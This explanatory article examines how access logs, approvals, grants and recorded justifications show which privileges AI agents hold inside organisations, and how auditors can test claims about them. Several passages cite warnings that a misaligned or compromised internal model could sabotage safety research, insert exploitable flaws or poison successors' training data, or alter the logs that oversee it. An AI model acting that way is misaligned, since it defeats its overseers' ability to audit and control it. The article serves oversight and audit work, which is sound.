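# Access logs and recorded justifications as evidence of AI systems' privileges inside organisations

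## What does an organisation record when it gives an AI system a privilege?

Access control is the part of computer security that determines which people and programs may read, change or run what. Most organisations manage it with software. An employee or a program requests access to, say, a database, someone with authority over the database approves the request, and an access-management system changes a setting to grant it. These steps usually leave log entries, which security staff, auditors and investigators use to find out who could do what, who approved it, and what reason the requester gave.

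Companies now also give access of this kind to AI systems. An *agent*, an AI system that chooses and carries out actions through software tools, can have an account, request permissions and use them, much as an employee or a scheduled program does. The companies that build the most advanced models use agents on their own research code and computing clusters. How well access records can show which AI systems inside an organisation held which permissions, and why, depends first on how those records are created.

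### Principals, privileges and grants

A *principal* is any identity that can hold a permission, whether it belongs to a person, a program or an agent. A *privilege* is permission for a principal to perform a given action on a given resource, so reading a data store and writing to it are separate privileges. A *grant* is the recorded decision that gives a principal a privilege, with its scope and expiry. Privileges are part of the system's current settings, which the data store checks on each request, while a grant records a past decision that should have produced those settings. An administrator can create a privilege without a grant by editing the settings by hand, and a grant can stay in the log long after somebody has removed the privilege.

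*Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), known as SP 800-53, is a widely used catalogue of security measures, or controls, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its families of controls include access control (AC) and audit and accountability (AU). NIST does not write the controls for a particular technology, and it leaves each organisation to decide details such as who must approve a new account, which kinds of event to log and how long to keep the entries. Two organisations can therefore both comply and hold very different records.

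NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue already covers software, since its access rules apply to "users or processes acting on behalf of users". Guidance specific to agents is still in development. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, originally called overlays for securing AI systems, lists single-agent and multi-agent systems among its proposed use cases. The annotated outline on the project's page, however, deals with predictive AI.

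Before a principal can use a privilege, it must pass two separate checks. *Authentication* establishes who is asking, by a password, a hardware key or, for a program, a cryptographic credential. *Authorisation* determines what that principal may do. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask the public about both checks for agents in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper from the same institute. They list existing standards that might serve: SPIFFE, a framework that issues cryptographic identities to running programs, and OAuth, under which one server issues tokens that another accepts as proof of permission. They leave open what information an agent's identity should carry, and whether the identity should be fixed or last only as long as a task.

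How an organisation assigns identities to its AI agents affects every later log entry. If each task gets a new identity, the log fills with short-lived names, and an auditor needs another record to tie them to one AI system. If a whole fleet of agents shares one lasting identity, runs with different instructions, and perhaps different underlying models, all appear under the same name. In either case, authentication shows that the process making the request held the right credential, but not which model was running behind it. When an agent works for an employee, the employee's identity is also involved.

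Organisations often bundle privileges into roles, so a grant tends to name a role rather than individual privileges. When an administrator adds a principal to the role "store contributor", the principal acquires every privilege in that role. To identify those privileges, a reader needs the role's definition as it stood on the day of the grant. Some systems instead decide each request as it arrives, using rules about job function, time of day or the classification of a document. NIST calls this attribute-based access control. Nobody approves the individual principal under such rules, so the closest thing to a grant is the rule itself, together with any record of who wrote it.

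### Why internal deployment raises the stakes

*Internal deployment* here means a developer's use of its own AI systems inside the company, whether or not it has released them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) and *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) limit the term to systems available exclusively to the developing organisation. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) deliberately drops "exclusively", because a model that customers can also use may do safety-critical work inside the company. This broader definition is better for access records, because a publicly available model with write access to a training cluster holds the same privilege as a secret model with that access.

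No customer-facing chatbot would get these privileges. Kwon and Casper's examples are read access to proprietary code, write access to experimental code, the ability to launch training runs, and connections to other internal AI systems. Developers may also run internal versions with fewer safeguards, including "helpful-only" models that comply with any request. Different privileges allow different harms. A principal that can read a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, may be able to copy it. One that can write to production code can change the software that customers and colleagues run, including the monitoring software. One that can launch training runs or edit training data can influence the next model. Charnock and colleagues warn that a misaligned or compromised model could manipulate safety research, insert exploitable flaws into code or poison its successors'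 training data.

These arguments are about what the privileges would make possible. They do not depend on any agent having bad intentions, since a hijacked or mistaken agent could use the same privileges. Kwon and Casper point out that when one system can invoke others, modify the code they depend on and start training runs, no single checkpoint captures the compound risk. An access log lists grants one at a time, so somebody has to notice that the agent with write access to the training store on Monday also received permission to start runs on Wednesday.

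Outsiders can learn a lot about a released product from users' reports, researchers' tests and press coverage. Kwon and Casper observe that a system kept inside the company produces no such signals, so information gets out only when the company discloses it. The company's own records may then be the only trace of what an agent could reach. Charnock and colleagues list questions that developers should answer about internal models, in addition to anything the law requires them to log. Their example questions include which tasks the models do, how long they run unsteered, what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, and which uses the company prohibits. They do not ask for a list of the privileges that the models hold. That seems an omission, since without such a list a developer that prohibits, for example, unsupervised access to customer data could hardly know that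 the ban holds.

Stix and colleagues use "privileged access" to mean the access that insiders, or other AI systems, have *to* an internal model. An organisation records this access too, but a log of which employees may use a model is not evidence of which stores, repositories and clusters the model itself may access.

### One request, four records

Suppose a developer runs a research agent under the account name research-agent-07. While preparing an evaluation, the agent finds damaged index files in the shared storage from which a training cluster's machines read their data. It has read access to this storage but not write access. At 09:02 it requests eight hours of write access, citing work ticket TRAIN-418, which a member of the data team opened the day before. An engineer, D. Reyes, approves the request at 09:10. The agent changes its first file at 09:14 and its last at 11:40.

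A well-equipped organisation would then have four records, collectively called *access records*. The agent writes to these systems only through its *harness*, the software that runs the agent and passes on its tool calls. The harness usually keeps its own log as well.

| Record | Fields, with the values in the example | Component that writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Request number 5531; requester research-agent-07; write access to train-store-3; eight hours; justification "rebuild damaged index files"; ticket TRAIN-418; 09:02 | The access-request service, from text that the harness sends |
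| Approval | Request number 5531; approver D. Reyes; decision "approved"; 09:10 | The access-request service, after the engineer signs in |
| Grant | research-agent-07 added to role "store contributor" on train-store-3; start 09:11; expiry 17:11; request number 5531 | The access-management system that changes the permission |
| Use | research-agent-07; write; name of the file; source address; success; 09:14, and further entries until 11:40 | The storage service, with a parallel entry in the harness's log |

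In a request record, the access-request service supplies the time and the identity it has authenticated, and it can confirm both. The justification is text from outside, which the service only stores. The same division exists in commercial products such as Microsoft Entra Privileged Identity Management (PIM), which organisations use to grant administrative roles for limited periods. In the activation form that Microsoft documents, the user narrows the request to particular resources, sets a start time if necessary, types into a box labelled "Reason" and presses "Activate". If the role requires approval, a notice appears that the request is pending. Microsoft's page describes a person using a browser, but it also covers activation through a programming interface, which software would presumably use.

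A reader looking up an approval afterwards needs to know where the product records each detail. Microsoft's *View activity and audit history for Azure resource roles* says that the log entry for an approved request shows the approver in the actor column and the reason in a status column. The entry's details give the ticket number on one tab and list the requester on another, among the event's "targets", with the type "Other". The requester is easier to find in the entry immediately above, which Microsoft says is typically the completed activation, with the requester as its actor.

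Auditors need a more reliable link between records than position in a list, however, which works only "typically". An identifier that all the records share, like number 5531 in the example, is better. Google Cloud has something close to this in its Access Transparency logs, which record what Google's staff do when they access a customer's content. Every access under a single justification, such as one support case, carries the same event identifier, according to Google Cloud's *Understanding and using Access Transparency logs*.

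An organisation also has to be able to prove who gave an approval. NIST's control AU-10 requires irrefutable evidence that an individual, or a process acting for one, performed a given action, and approving is one of the actions an organisation might cover. A digital signature by the engineer would be strong enough evidence. In the example, the only evidence is the engineer's signed-in session at 09:10, which anyone at the engineer's unlocked computer could have used.

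The grant record shows what the access-management system changed, which can differ from both the request and the reason. Here the justification concerned index files, but the role allows writing anywhere on the store. The agent worked for under two and a half hours, but its privilege ran for eight. Neither gap is evidence of wrongdoing. Under NIST's principle of least privilege (AC-6), the organisation should allow only the access the task needs, but Booth and colleagues ask how anyone can apply this to an agent whose actions are hard to predict at deployment. Until someone answers that question, it is easier to grant broad access, and a reader of the log should expect agents to hold more access than they use.

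For the use record, control AU-3 sets out what an entry must establish:

- the type of event
- when it happened
- where it happened
- its source
- its outcome
- the identity of the individuals, subjects or objects involved

NIST's list does not include a reason, so the storage service's entry for 09:14 can satisfy NIST completely without showing why the agent changed the file, unless the organisation has added a field for it. The reason is in the request record, which has to be linked to the log entry. PIM links them by time. An administrator can open a role activation and see what the user did in Azure, Microsoft's cloud, while it lasted. If research-agent-07 was busy with a second job that morning, actions from that job would appear under the same activation, beside an unrelated justification.

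The log may also contain no entry for the agent's use of the privilege, which would leave the organisation with good evidence that the agent could write to the store but none of whether it did. Under AU-2, an organisation chooses which types of event to log and records why that selection is adequate for later investigations. NIST gives the example of a system that can log every file access, successful or not, but does so only in specific circumstances to avoid slowing down. An organisation is likely to limit logging on a busy training store for the same reason. Control AC-6(9) does call for logging the use of privileged functions, but the catalogue's examples include creating accounts, managing cryptographic keys and disabling security measures, and an ordinary write to a data store may not qualify.

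Access Transparency is unusual because its use records include a reason for the access. According to Google Cloud, its entries list the affected resource and action, the time, the reason (such as a support case number) and data about the person acting, such as their location. Google Cloud says the permission type field shows the maximum permission present, which may not be the operation the person performed. The logs also record the time the logging pipeline received an access separately from the time it wrote the entry, which matters when putting events from several systems in order.

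Two gaps in what PIM shows are easy to overlook. According to Microsoft, the PIM history for Entra roles goes back only 30 days unless the organisation routes the data to a storage account. And if an outside service provider manages part of the organisation's cloud through Azure Lighthouse, PIM's view of Azure resources omits the role assignments that the provider authorises.

### Standing, temporary and emergency access

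The research agent received *just-in-time access*, a privilege given on request for a limited time and then removed. It could instead have had a *standing privilege*, such as permanent write access to the store, which remains in place whether or not a task needs it. The records of a standing privilege consist only of one grant, possibly years old, and use entries with no corresponding requests. The original reason, if anyone recorded it, concerned the agent's purpose at the time. NIST addresses this with periodic review (AC-6(7)), in which the organisation checks whether the rationale for a privilege still holds and removes the privilege if it does not. Each documented review adds a dated decision to the records.

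If a program runs with more privileges than the person who starts it, that person indirectly gains the extra privileges. The catalogue describes this side effect for software in general (AC-6(8)), and it applies to AI agents with standing privileges. An intern who may give instructions to an agent with standing write access to the training store can, in effect, write to the store too, although no grant in the intern's name will show it.

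Just-in-time access leaves a fuller record, since each period of access has its own request and expiry. It still involves standing rights, though. PIM distinguishes *active* role assignments, which are in force, from *eligible* ones, which give the holder a standing right to request activation. In the example, a list of active assignments from 08:00 that day would omit the research agent's write access. In a PIM-like system, a list of eligible assignments would show that the agent could get this access with a single request. Microsoft lets administrators export both lists.

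Approval is optional in such systems. Where a role does not require it, the requester enters a reason and activates the role alone, so the log contains a request and a grant but no approval from a second party. That is plainly too little for some roles. Tenable's *5.3.5 (L1) Ensure approval is required for Privileged Role Administrator activation*, a configuration check from a security company, recommends requiring approval for the Entra role whose holder can manage the assignment of every other Entra role, including the most powerful one. Because the holder can grant privileges at will, all later grants depend on who could activate the role and whether anyone else had to agree.

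In an emergency, an organisation may grant access first and record the justification later. Suppose that at 03:00 a faulty job starts overwriting good data on the store and no approver answers. Many organisations have "break-glass" access, which lets the on-call engineer, or an agent with that authority, get in at once, and somebody reviews the matter later. NIST accepts that activating an emergency account may bypass the normal authorisation process. It also provides for an "audited override" of automated access controls (AC-3(10)), by roles and under conditions that the organisation has defined. A reason written at 09:02 for work at 09:14 is at least a prediction that later log entries could contradict, but a justification written hours or days after emergency access comes from someone who already knows how things turned out and can fit the reason to the log.

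Emergency accounts are meant to be short-lived. AC-2(2) requires the system to remove or disable them automatically after a set period, so an administrator doesn't have to remember to do it. NIST warns against confusing them with accounts of last resort, such as a local login for use when the network is down. Those accounts have no removal date, so they correctly appear in the records as standing privileges.

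For especially sensitive actions, an organisation can require two authorised people to approve before the action goes ahead. NIST calls this dual authorization (AC-3(2)) and suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder. The log should show two approvals under two identities for the same request number. Selecting several possible approvers in PIM does not create this requirement because, as Tenable describes it, approval from any one of them is enough.

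When an employee makes a request and a colleague approves it, two people have considered it, and some organisations may accept that as meeting their two-person rule. If an agent makes the request instead, the same pair of log entries represents only one person. NIST's wording, "two authorized individuals", would ordinarily be read as excluding the agent, so the request from research-agent-07 would need a second human approver. An organisation's software can enforce that reading only if it can tell an agent's account from a person's, an ability that Booth and colleagues list among the things their project would explore.

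### Free text, codes and tickets

A *justification* is the reason recorded for a request, either as free text, as a category or as a link to a work item. SP 800-53 specifies little about its form. It requires a written rationale in a few places, for example in a system's security plan when the organisation allows privileged commands over a network (AC-6(3)), but that rationale is written once for the whole arrangement. Whether and how a reason is recorded for each request depends largely on what the product provides and what the organisation makes compulsory.

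PIM's "Reason" box collects free text. A requester can write something specific, such as "rebuild damaged index files", which gives the engineer information that no reason code would, or something as vague as "needed for work". Microsoft presents the feature as a way to understand why users activate roles, which is fair as long as a person reads the entries. Software can count the entries, but sorting ten thousand differently worded sentences by purpose is much harder, and a system that must decide in milliseconds whether to release a key can make little use of prose.

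Categories of justification suit machines because software can both generate them and act on them. Google Cloud's Key Access Justifications is a service for customers who want control over the encryption keys that protect their stored data. Google Cloud's *Overview of Key Access Justifications* explains that the service directs Google's systems to automatically generate a justification code for each cryptographic operation with an enrolled key. A policy can then act on the code before the operation happens. *Managing Google EKM Endpoint Policies*, from Thales, which sells external key managers, describes a setting for the reason a request must carry before the manager will encrypt or decrypt a key. Google Cloud cautions that customers who deny requests with the code for Google-initiated service make their own service less reliable and hinder Google's recovery from outages.

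Categories are weak evidence of purpose because they are broad. In Google Cloud's *Justification reason codes*, the code CUSTOMER_INITIATED_ACCESS covers any access that customers make to their own data, through their own account and within their access policy. It also covers operations that follow indirectly from the customer's activity, such as logging. The code helps to distinguish the customer's activity from Google's, but it is almost useless to a company that wants to know why its own agent read a file. An agent working under the company's account would produce the same code whether it was repairing an index or copying the whole store. The code confirms that the access was within policy, but doesn't record its purpose. Codes are also hard to compare between products, even from the same vendor. Google Cloud tells customers that the codes in Key Access Justifications are similar to those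 in Access Transparency but not equivalent, and should not be compared directly.

A ticket number points to a document outside the access system, with its own author, date and history, which makes it the most informative of the three in the running example. A member of the data team wrote TRAIN-418 before the agent asked for anything, so a reader need not take the agent's word that the index files needed repair. But the access system may record whatever number the requester enters without checking it, and "TRAIN-148" would look just as good in the log. thenote.app's *Bring business logic into PIM role activation workflows*, a third-party summary of a Microsoft announcement and so a weak source, reports that PIM now has a preview feature that calls an organisation's own software during activation, for instance to check a ticket number against the ticketing system. It adds that organisations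 previously had to do such checks by hand outside PIM. A ticket can also change after the request. If the data team rewrites TRAIN-418 in the afternoon, the log still shows the same number, and only the ticketing system's edit history, if it keeps one, can show what the engineer would have read at 09:10.

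## What can access records prove about an AI system's privileges?

A company might write "our agents only have the access they need" in a security document or an answer to a customer. The request, approval, grant and use records for research-agent-07 are relevant to that claim, but nobody could use them to check it. The claim does not specify the agents, the resources, the period or what counts as "need", so two auditors could defend opposite conclusions from the same logs.

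Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, a book chapter with six co-authors, sets out what a statement like this needs before anyone can check it. A claim is *auditable* when it specifies four elements:

- the policy, and which version of it applies
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the records needed to settle it, which the auditor must be able to obtain from named writers
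- the decision rule, which fixes in advance which findings lead to which verdict

The claim "Our agent is safe" does not meet this definition, whatever the logs show. The definition includes the writer of each record because an auditor's trust in a record depends on who wrote it and who could have changed it. An approval logged by an agent's own harness is weaker evidence than one logged by the access-request service, even if the two entries have identical text.

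Zhao gives a rule with three verdicts for claims that every action of some kind met a policy. The claim is CONTRADICTED when the required records show that an authenticated action within its scope violated the policy. If the violation is that something is missing, such as a grant, the record that should contain it must be complete for the relevant period. The claim is SUPPORTED when there is evidence that the records captured every action in scope, and each of those actions met the policy. Otherwise the claim is UNDECIDABLE, and the auditor names the missing record.

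### Criteria, occurrence and completeness

Zhao takes this structure from professional auditing, where the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the main international standards. Its *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) covers engagements in which a practitioner checks subject matter other than past financial information against benchmarks called *criteria*. Before accepting the work, the practitioner must determine whether the criteria are suitable, which includes being relevant, reliable and neutral. The practitioner must also expect to be able to obtain the evidence needed for a conclusion. If a precondition is missing and the client cannot fix it, the practitioner must not accept the work as an assurance engagement unless the law requires it. In Zhao's adaptation, the policy and its version are the criteria, the actions and period are the subject matter, and the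 access records are the evidence.

The standard also bars a practitioner from agreeing to new terms without a reasonable justification, and from disregarding evidence obtained before the change. Suppose an auditor finds an unapproved write dated 17 June and the company then proposes to limit the claim to the first half of June. The write would stay in evidence even if the terms changed. Fixing all four elements beforehand gives a claim about agents similar protection.

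A second standard, the IAASB's *ISA 315 (Revised 2019)*, concerns the risk that financial statements are materially wrong. The assertions it has auditors consider, as listed by the accountancy body ACCA, include *occurrence* (the recorded events happened) and *completeness* (every event that should be in the records is there). To test occurrence in a harness's log, an auditor starts from an entry in that log and looks for the matching write in the storage service's log. To test completeness, the auditor starts from the storage service's log and looks for the matching entry in the harness's. If the agent made four writes but the harness logged only three, the occurrence test would not reveal the missing entry.

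### One claim about one store in June

In the running example, the company's sentence could become an auditable claim about the training store. Suppose the company calls its policy on agents' write access S-4.

| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Statement | "Our agents only have the access they need." |
| Policy and version | S-4, version 2: each write to train-store-3 from an AI agent's account must fall within a grant to that account. A signed-in engineer must approve the grant before the write, the request must cite a ticket that a person opened earlier, and the grant may last at most eight hours. |
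| Actions and period | All successful writes to train-store-3 from accounts registered to AI agents, 1–30 June 2026 |
| Records and writers | Harness log (research team); approvals and grants (access-request service and access-management system, run by the identity team); writes (storage service, run by the storage team); tickets (ticketing system, run by the data team) |
| Decision rule | Zhao's three verdicts. The storage service's log, if complete for June, is the evidence that the auditor has seen every write. |

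The auditable claim, that every write in scope met S-4, version 2, is much narrower than the original sentence. It replaces "have" with "use", so it does not cover a privilege that an agent held all month without using. It replaces "need" with a ticket, an approval and a time limit, which can all be recorded. An agent that cited damaged index files and then changed some other file within its eight hours would still comply, because its role covers the whole store. A stricter policy could require the grant to name a folder, but the access-management system would then have to record one.

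Defining the scope by account is also a choice. Zhao's worked case concerns emails that an agent sent, and one email from the agent's account stays UNDECIDABLE because a person might have been using the account. The June claim avoids this problem by covering everything the account did, but it misses any agent that works through an employee's account.

#### Configuration only

Suppose the auditor first receives an export of the access settings, dated 30 June. It lists the accounts that hold or may request the "store contributor" role, along with the role's definition. These settings show that research-agent-07 could obtain write access to the whole store with one request. The June claim remains UNDECIDABLE, because the export doesn't record writes. The settings may also have been different on 12 June, if an administrator changed them before the export.

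Zhao gives the example of an email agent whose list of permitted tools puts no limit on recipients. The agent could email any domain, although its task involves a single outside lawyer. Zhao distinguishes the configuration declared before a run, the steps recorded during the run, and the record of the finished run. The configuration can show what the agent was able to do, but only a record of the run shows what it did, including whom it emailed.

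A use record is limited evidence of what an agent could have done. A successful write shows that the store's settings allowed it at that moment. A month without writes doesn't show whether the agent had no access or had full access and never used it. An auditor would need the history of the store's settings throughout June to check the separate, stronger claim that no agent *held* write access outside an approved grant.

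#### Records that match

The auditor now obtains the other records and starts with the write at 09:14 on 9 June. The storage service's entry matches the account and falls within the hours of the grant that the access-management system logged under request 5531. The access-request service shows that D. Reyes approved that request beforehand, and the ticketing system shows that a member of the data team opened TRAIN-418 on 8 June. This write met S-4, and the finding does not depend on anything the agent or its harness recorded.

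That finding covers only one write. If the storage service logged 2,340 writes from agents' accounts in June, the auditor still has 2,339 to match. Software can do most of the matching if the entries share an identifier.

#### A use with no grant

At 22:46 on 17 June the storage service logged another successful write by research-agent-07. The access-management system's log contains no grant that covers the write, but the account must have had the privilege because the service accepted it. An administrator may have added the privilege to the role by hand, or the system may have failed to remove it when an earlier grant expired.

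The June claim is CONTRADICTED if the grant log is complete for the relevant period. That period is short because the policy limits each grant to eight hours. A grant still in force at 22:46 must have begun after 14:46, so the log only has to be complete from then on, provided that the system records each grant when it takes effect.

The research team might point to its harness log, which records a confirmation in the agent's chat window at 22:45 under Reyes's name. Zhao's case depends on the same kind of entry. An email went out after a confirmation in the agent's own interface, but the server that issues grants had no grant for it. A draft standard for agent identity, quoted in the chapter, states that such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization". Under S-4 the confirmation is not a grant, so it does not change the verdict. The verdict concerns only the policy, not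 what Reyes intended or who is responsible.

#### A lost log

On 23 June the storage service logged a write by a second agent. The harness entry for it has no request number, and the identity team lost its approval and grant records for 22 and 23 June when it moved them to a new system. No surviving record shows a grant, but the record of one may have been lost, so this write is UNDECIDABLE. Zhao would consider it an error to report a policy violation here, but would report the lost records as a separate record-keeping failure.

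The June claim stays CONTRADICTED because of the write on 17 June. Without that write, the lost records would have made the whole claim UNDECIDABLE, even if every other write matched.

A field missing from the log's design has a wider effect than a lost day of records. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), which Zhao co-authored and Zhao's chapter extends, proves that a rule software can check mechanically is undecidable for a given record if a field needed to decide it is missing from every recorded step that could bear on the rule, however many events the record contains. This follows almost directly from the definition, since a decision needs every required field to appear somewhere. If the access-management system did not record when grants expire, no write in June could pass S-4's eight-hour test, and more log entries would not help. Nian and colleagues also point out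 that later analysis cannot restore a field the system never captured.

Such omissions can begin in the standards. According to Zhao, the minimum audit fields in the draft on agent identity include the action requested but omit the details that determine its effect, such as an email's recipient. An equivalent entry for the training store would record a write but not the name of the file.

### Same records, same verdict

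Zhao argues that UNDECIDABLE is sometimes the only correct verdict an auditor can give, and proves this within an explicit model.

The audited party in the model is the agent together with the team that runs it. It writes its own records and may sign them. It may leave out an action, but it never records an action it did not take. An independent writer, such as a gateway or authorisation server run by another team, is outside the audited party's control. It accurately records whatever passes through it, and the audited party cannot alter or forge its records. When an independent writer records an approval from a signed-in account, the approval came from the account's holder. A record is complete if it contains every event of its kind in the period.

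A *world* is one possible history of the period, including the records it left, that fits these assumptions. A decision rule is *sound* if it uses only the records and returns SUPPORTED only when the claim is true and CONTRADICTED only when the claim is false.

Now suppose the auditor has only the harness's log for 12 June, which contains two writes, both with valid grants. If the agent made only those two writes, the claim holds for that day. But the log would be the same if the agent had also made a third write without a grant and the harness had left it out, in which case the claim fails.

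A rule that uses only the harness's log must therefore give the same verdict in both worlds. SUPPORTED would be wrong in the world with the third write, and CONTRADICTED would be wrong in the world without it, so a sound rule can return only UNDECIDABLE. The same argument proves the "same records" lemma for any two worlds that have identical records but differ in whether the claim is true. A more sophisticated analysis of the log cannot change this result.

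The storage service's log does separate them, because it records the third write. The entry shows that the write happened but not whether anyone had approved it, so the auditor also needs the grant log.

### One exception against every case

The write of 17 June was enough to refute the claim without the other 2,339. Zhao proves that one action is sufficient if the records show that it was in scope and the grant log, complete for the relevant period, contains no grant covering it. Independent writers are accurate and the audited party invents no actions, so the action took place in every world that could have produced these records. A complete grant log would contain any grant that covered the action, and the audited party could not have deleted that grant. The claim is therefore false in all of those worlds, and no later record can change that.

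Supporting the claim, however, requires a match for every write. An auditor who has matched 2,339 writes must still match the last one, and also needs grounds for believing that the storage service logged them all. Zhao derives three limits on support from the same lemma. They concern unrecorded actions, approvals that only the agent's side recorded, and the fact that signatures cannot reveal a missing entry. These limits set necessary conditions, but meeting them may not be enough. Sufficient support also requires something like a gateway that no action can bypass.

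An organisation can learn a lot from simple checks when it is looking for exceptions. A script that compares each day's writes with that day's grants may find a violation within minutes. If it finds nothing, the claim is no closer to SUPPORTED unless somebody has established that both logs are complete.

Zhao's standard is stricter than professional practice. ISAE 3000 allows a practitioner to give *reasonable assurance* after reducing the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level. It also requires practitioners to consider materiality, so a trivial error need not invalidate a whole statement. Zhao deliberately leaves out materiality and sampling. One unapproved write among 2,340 therefore contradicts the claim, and the records can't support the claim if there is even one possible world with a hidden write, however improbable.

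The strictness makes the verdicts clear but coarse. An auditor with a harness log, a tested backup of the store and no sign of tampering knows far more than one with a settings export, yet both may have to report UNDECIDABLE. A report that gave only the verdict would hide this difference. The requirement to name the missing record helps readers judge how much its absence matters.

### How well the assumptions fit a company

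Zhao counts another team's server as independent. By that standard, an internal auditor checking the research team's agents could treat records kept by the identity and storage teams as independent. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes an internal auditor who would report to the board. It includes access controls and logging in the scope of an audit of the company's systems, and lists logs among the technical information the auditor might need.

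For a regulator or customer, the audited party is the whole company, including its identity and storage teams, so every record in the June worksheet comes from the audited party. By the lemma, no sound rule could then return SUPPORTED unless someone outside the company's control, perhaps a cloud provider, kept a record of the writes. A finding of contradiction is easier to defend in practice. Strictly, the company's grant log could be missing a real grant, but a company that has vouched for the log's completeness would struggle to argue that it was. Few outsiders were attempting such checks when Gomez and colleagues wrote, and they found that external assurance largely did not cover the internal use of models before release.

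Two other assumptions of the model can fail inside the company. The first is that an approval from a signed-in account came from the account's holder, but someone else could have given it from an unlocked computer. The second is that the agent cannot alter the independent records, but it could if it can change the storage service's code or has administrator rights over its logs. Before relying on any record, an auditor should therefore find out which agents had the privileges to alter it.

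Nobody has yet shown how the method performs on real records. The worked case uses records that Zhao and the co-authors constructed for teaching, and they state, "We did not test the method." They outline a test in which researchers would plant known violations in a complete set of records and then delete fields, entries or the whole independent record. The researchers would score the method on correct verdicts, correct answers of UNDECIDABLE, false findings of contradiction and the time each check takes. The lemma and the one-exception proposition follow from the assumptions, so they do not depend on such a test. A test could show whether auditors apply the rule consistently and how often real access logs permit any verdict other than UNDECIDABLE.

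### Single actions, and the decisions around them

*Auditable Agents* describes how to reach a verdict on a single action. According to Nian and colleagues, a defensible verdict identifies the action and its context, states whether the action complied with a specified policy, names the responsible component or chain, and specifies what protects the supporting record from alteration. For the write of 17 June, the context would include whether the store had refused an earlier attempt, and the chain would lead back from the agent to whoever gave it the task. Zhao's verdict on a claim includes neither the context nor the chain, and the chapter leaves responsibility across chains of delegating agents to future work. *Auditable Agents*, the older framework, would therefore be more useful for investigating a single incident.

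Nian and colleagues' measures are harder to use on an access log. *Action coverage rate* is the share of relevant actions that appear in the record. *Record fidelity* is the average share of necessary fields preserved for each recorded action. If an agent made four writes and its harness logged three of them, each with four of the five necessary fields, coverage is 0.75 and fidelity is 0.8. But an auditor who has only the harness's log does not know that there were four writes, and so cannot calculate coverage. A record from another writer, which Zhao demands, would supply the missing number. Nian and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with phases of a run, such as retries and approvals, where their measure does not distinguish a phase that never happened from one that nobody recorded.

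The earlier paper offers some evidence that good records can be kept without much delay. It cites a software layer that intercepts an agent's tool calls before they run and records the arguments, output, time and policy decision. The layer added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call over 1,000 calls. It captured the immediate executor more reliably than the chain of delegation behind it. The tool is the authors' own, and they have not completely audited a deployed system.

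In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) propose a ledger that records an organisation's approvals, waivers and attestations in the same sequence as technical events, such as the start of a training run or the deployment of a model. Each entry includes a cryptographic fingerprint of the one before, so later edits can be detected. Entries for decisions also include an owner, a rationale or statement, the scope, any conditions, and references to tickets or risk assessments. They built a small open-source library to show that existing tools can feed such a ledger.

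The June claim concerns accounts. Even if an account's writes matched its grants perfectly, that would not establish which *AI system* held the privilege. The ledger that Ojewale and colleagues propose could fill this gap by recording which approved model version went into which deployment, and when its configuration changed. With those entries and a list of the accounts that each deployment uses, an auditor could connect research-agent-07 on 17 June to a particular model. The ledger would provide less evidence of what the agent then did. Nian and colleagues object that its events follow a model from training to monitoring but leave out tool calls, retries and handovers between agents, so the storage service's log would still have to supply the writes.

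The ledger also records a rationale beside every approval, so it comes closest of the three to showing why a system held a privilege. Ojewale and colleagues caution that a trail establishes the order of events but doesn't show that one caused another. The records can prove that Reyes's approval came before the agent's first write, but an auditor would need other evidence to conclude that the agent made the change to repair the index.

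## How can an auditor tell whether a log was altered or is missing entries?

The June claim failed because of one entry in the storage service's log, the write at 22:46 on 17 June. The auditor would have found no violation if an administrator had deleted that entry before the auditor arrived, or if the storage service had never logged the write. *Integrity*, unlike completeness, concerns only the entries in the log, and means that nobody has changed them since the logging software wrote them. Cryptography is good at exposing a loss of integrity, but the auditor needs a separate record of the same events to find one that nobody logged.

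### Hash chains and signatures

A *cryptographic hash function* turns any data into a short value of fixed length, 32 bytes in the case of the widely used SHA-256. The same data always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find different data with that hash. In a *hash chain*, the logging software computes a hash for each entry from the entry itself and the hash before it:

h₁ = H(h₀ ‖ e₁), h₂ = H(h₁ ‖ e₂), …, hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ eₙ)

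Here H is the hash function, eᵢ is entry number i, h₀ is a fixed starting value and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. The last hash, called the *head*, depends on every entry in the log.

Suppose the write of 17 June is entry 1,412 of the 2,340 in the storage log. If an administrator changes the account name in that entry, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it. An auditor who noted the head on 30 June and recomputes the chain will get a different one. But the administrator can also recompute the chain, in less than a second, so an auditor who receives only the altered file with its new hashes will find nothing wrong.

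A digital signature makes it a little harder for the administrator to alter the log undetected. The storage service signs the head with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The administrator now needs the private key as well as the file, but the key is often on the same machine.

*Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a way to protect logs on a machine that an attacker may later capture. The attacker can't read the entries written before the capture, and can't change or destroy them without being detected. One way to get this kind of protection is to change the key after every entry. The logging machine and a trusted machine elsewhere start with the same secret key. The logging machine uses it to authenticate the first entry, hashes it to produce the next key, and erases the old one. Someone who takes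 over at entry 2,000 finds only the current key and can't run the hash function backwards to recover the key for entry 1,412. The trusted machine can compute every key from the original secret, so it can check the whole log.

The protection ends once an attacker captures the machine, because the attacker then has the current key and can log anything. It therefore works well against an intruder who breaks in after logging has begun, but much less well against an administrator who has controlled the machine since it was installed.

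### Merkle trees

Checking one entry in a long hash chain is slow because the auditor needs data on every later entry, up to the head. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) replaces the chain with a version of a Merkle tree.

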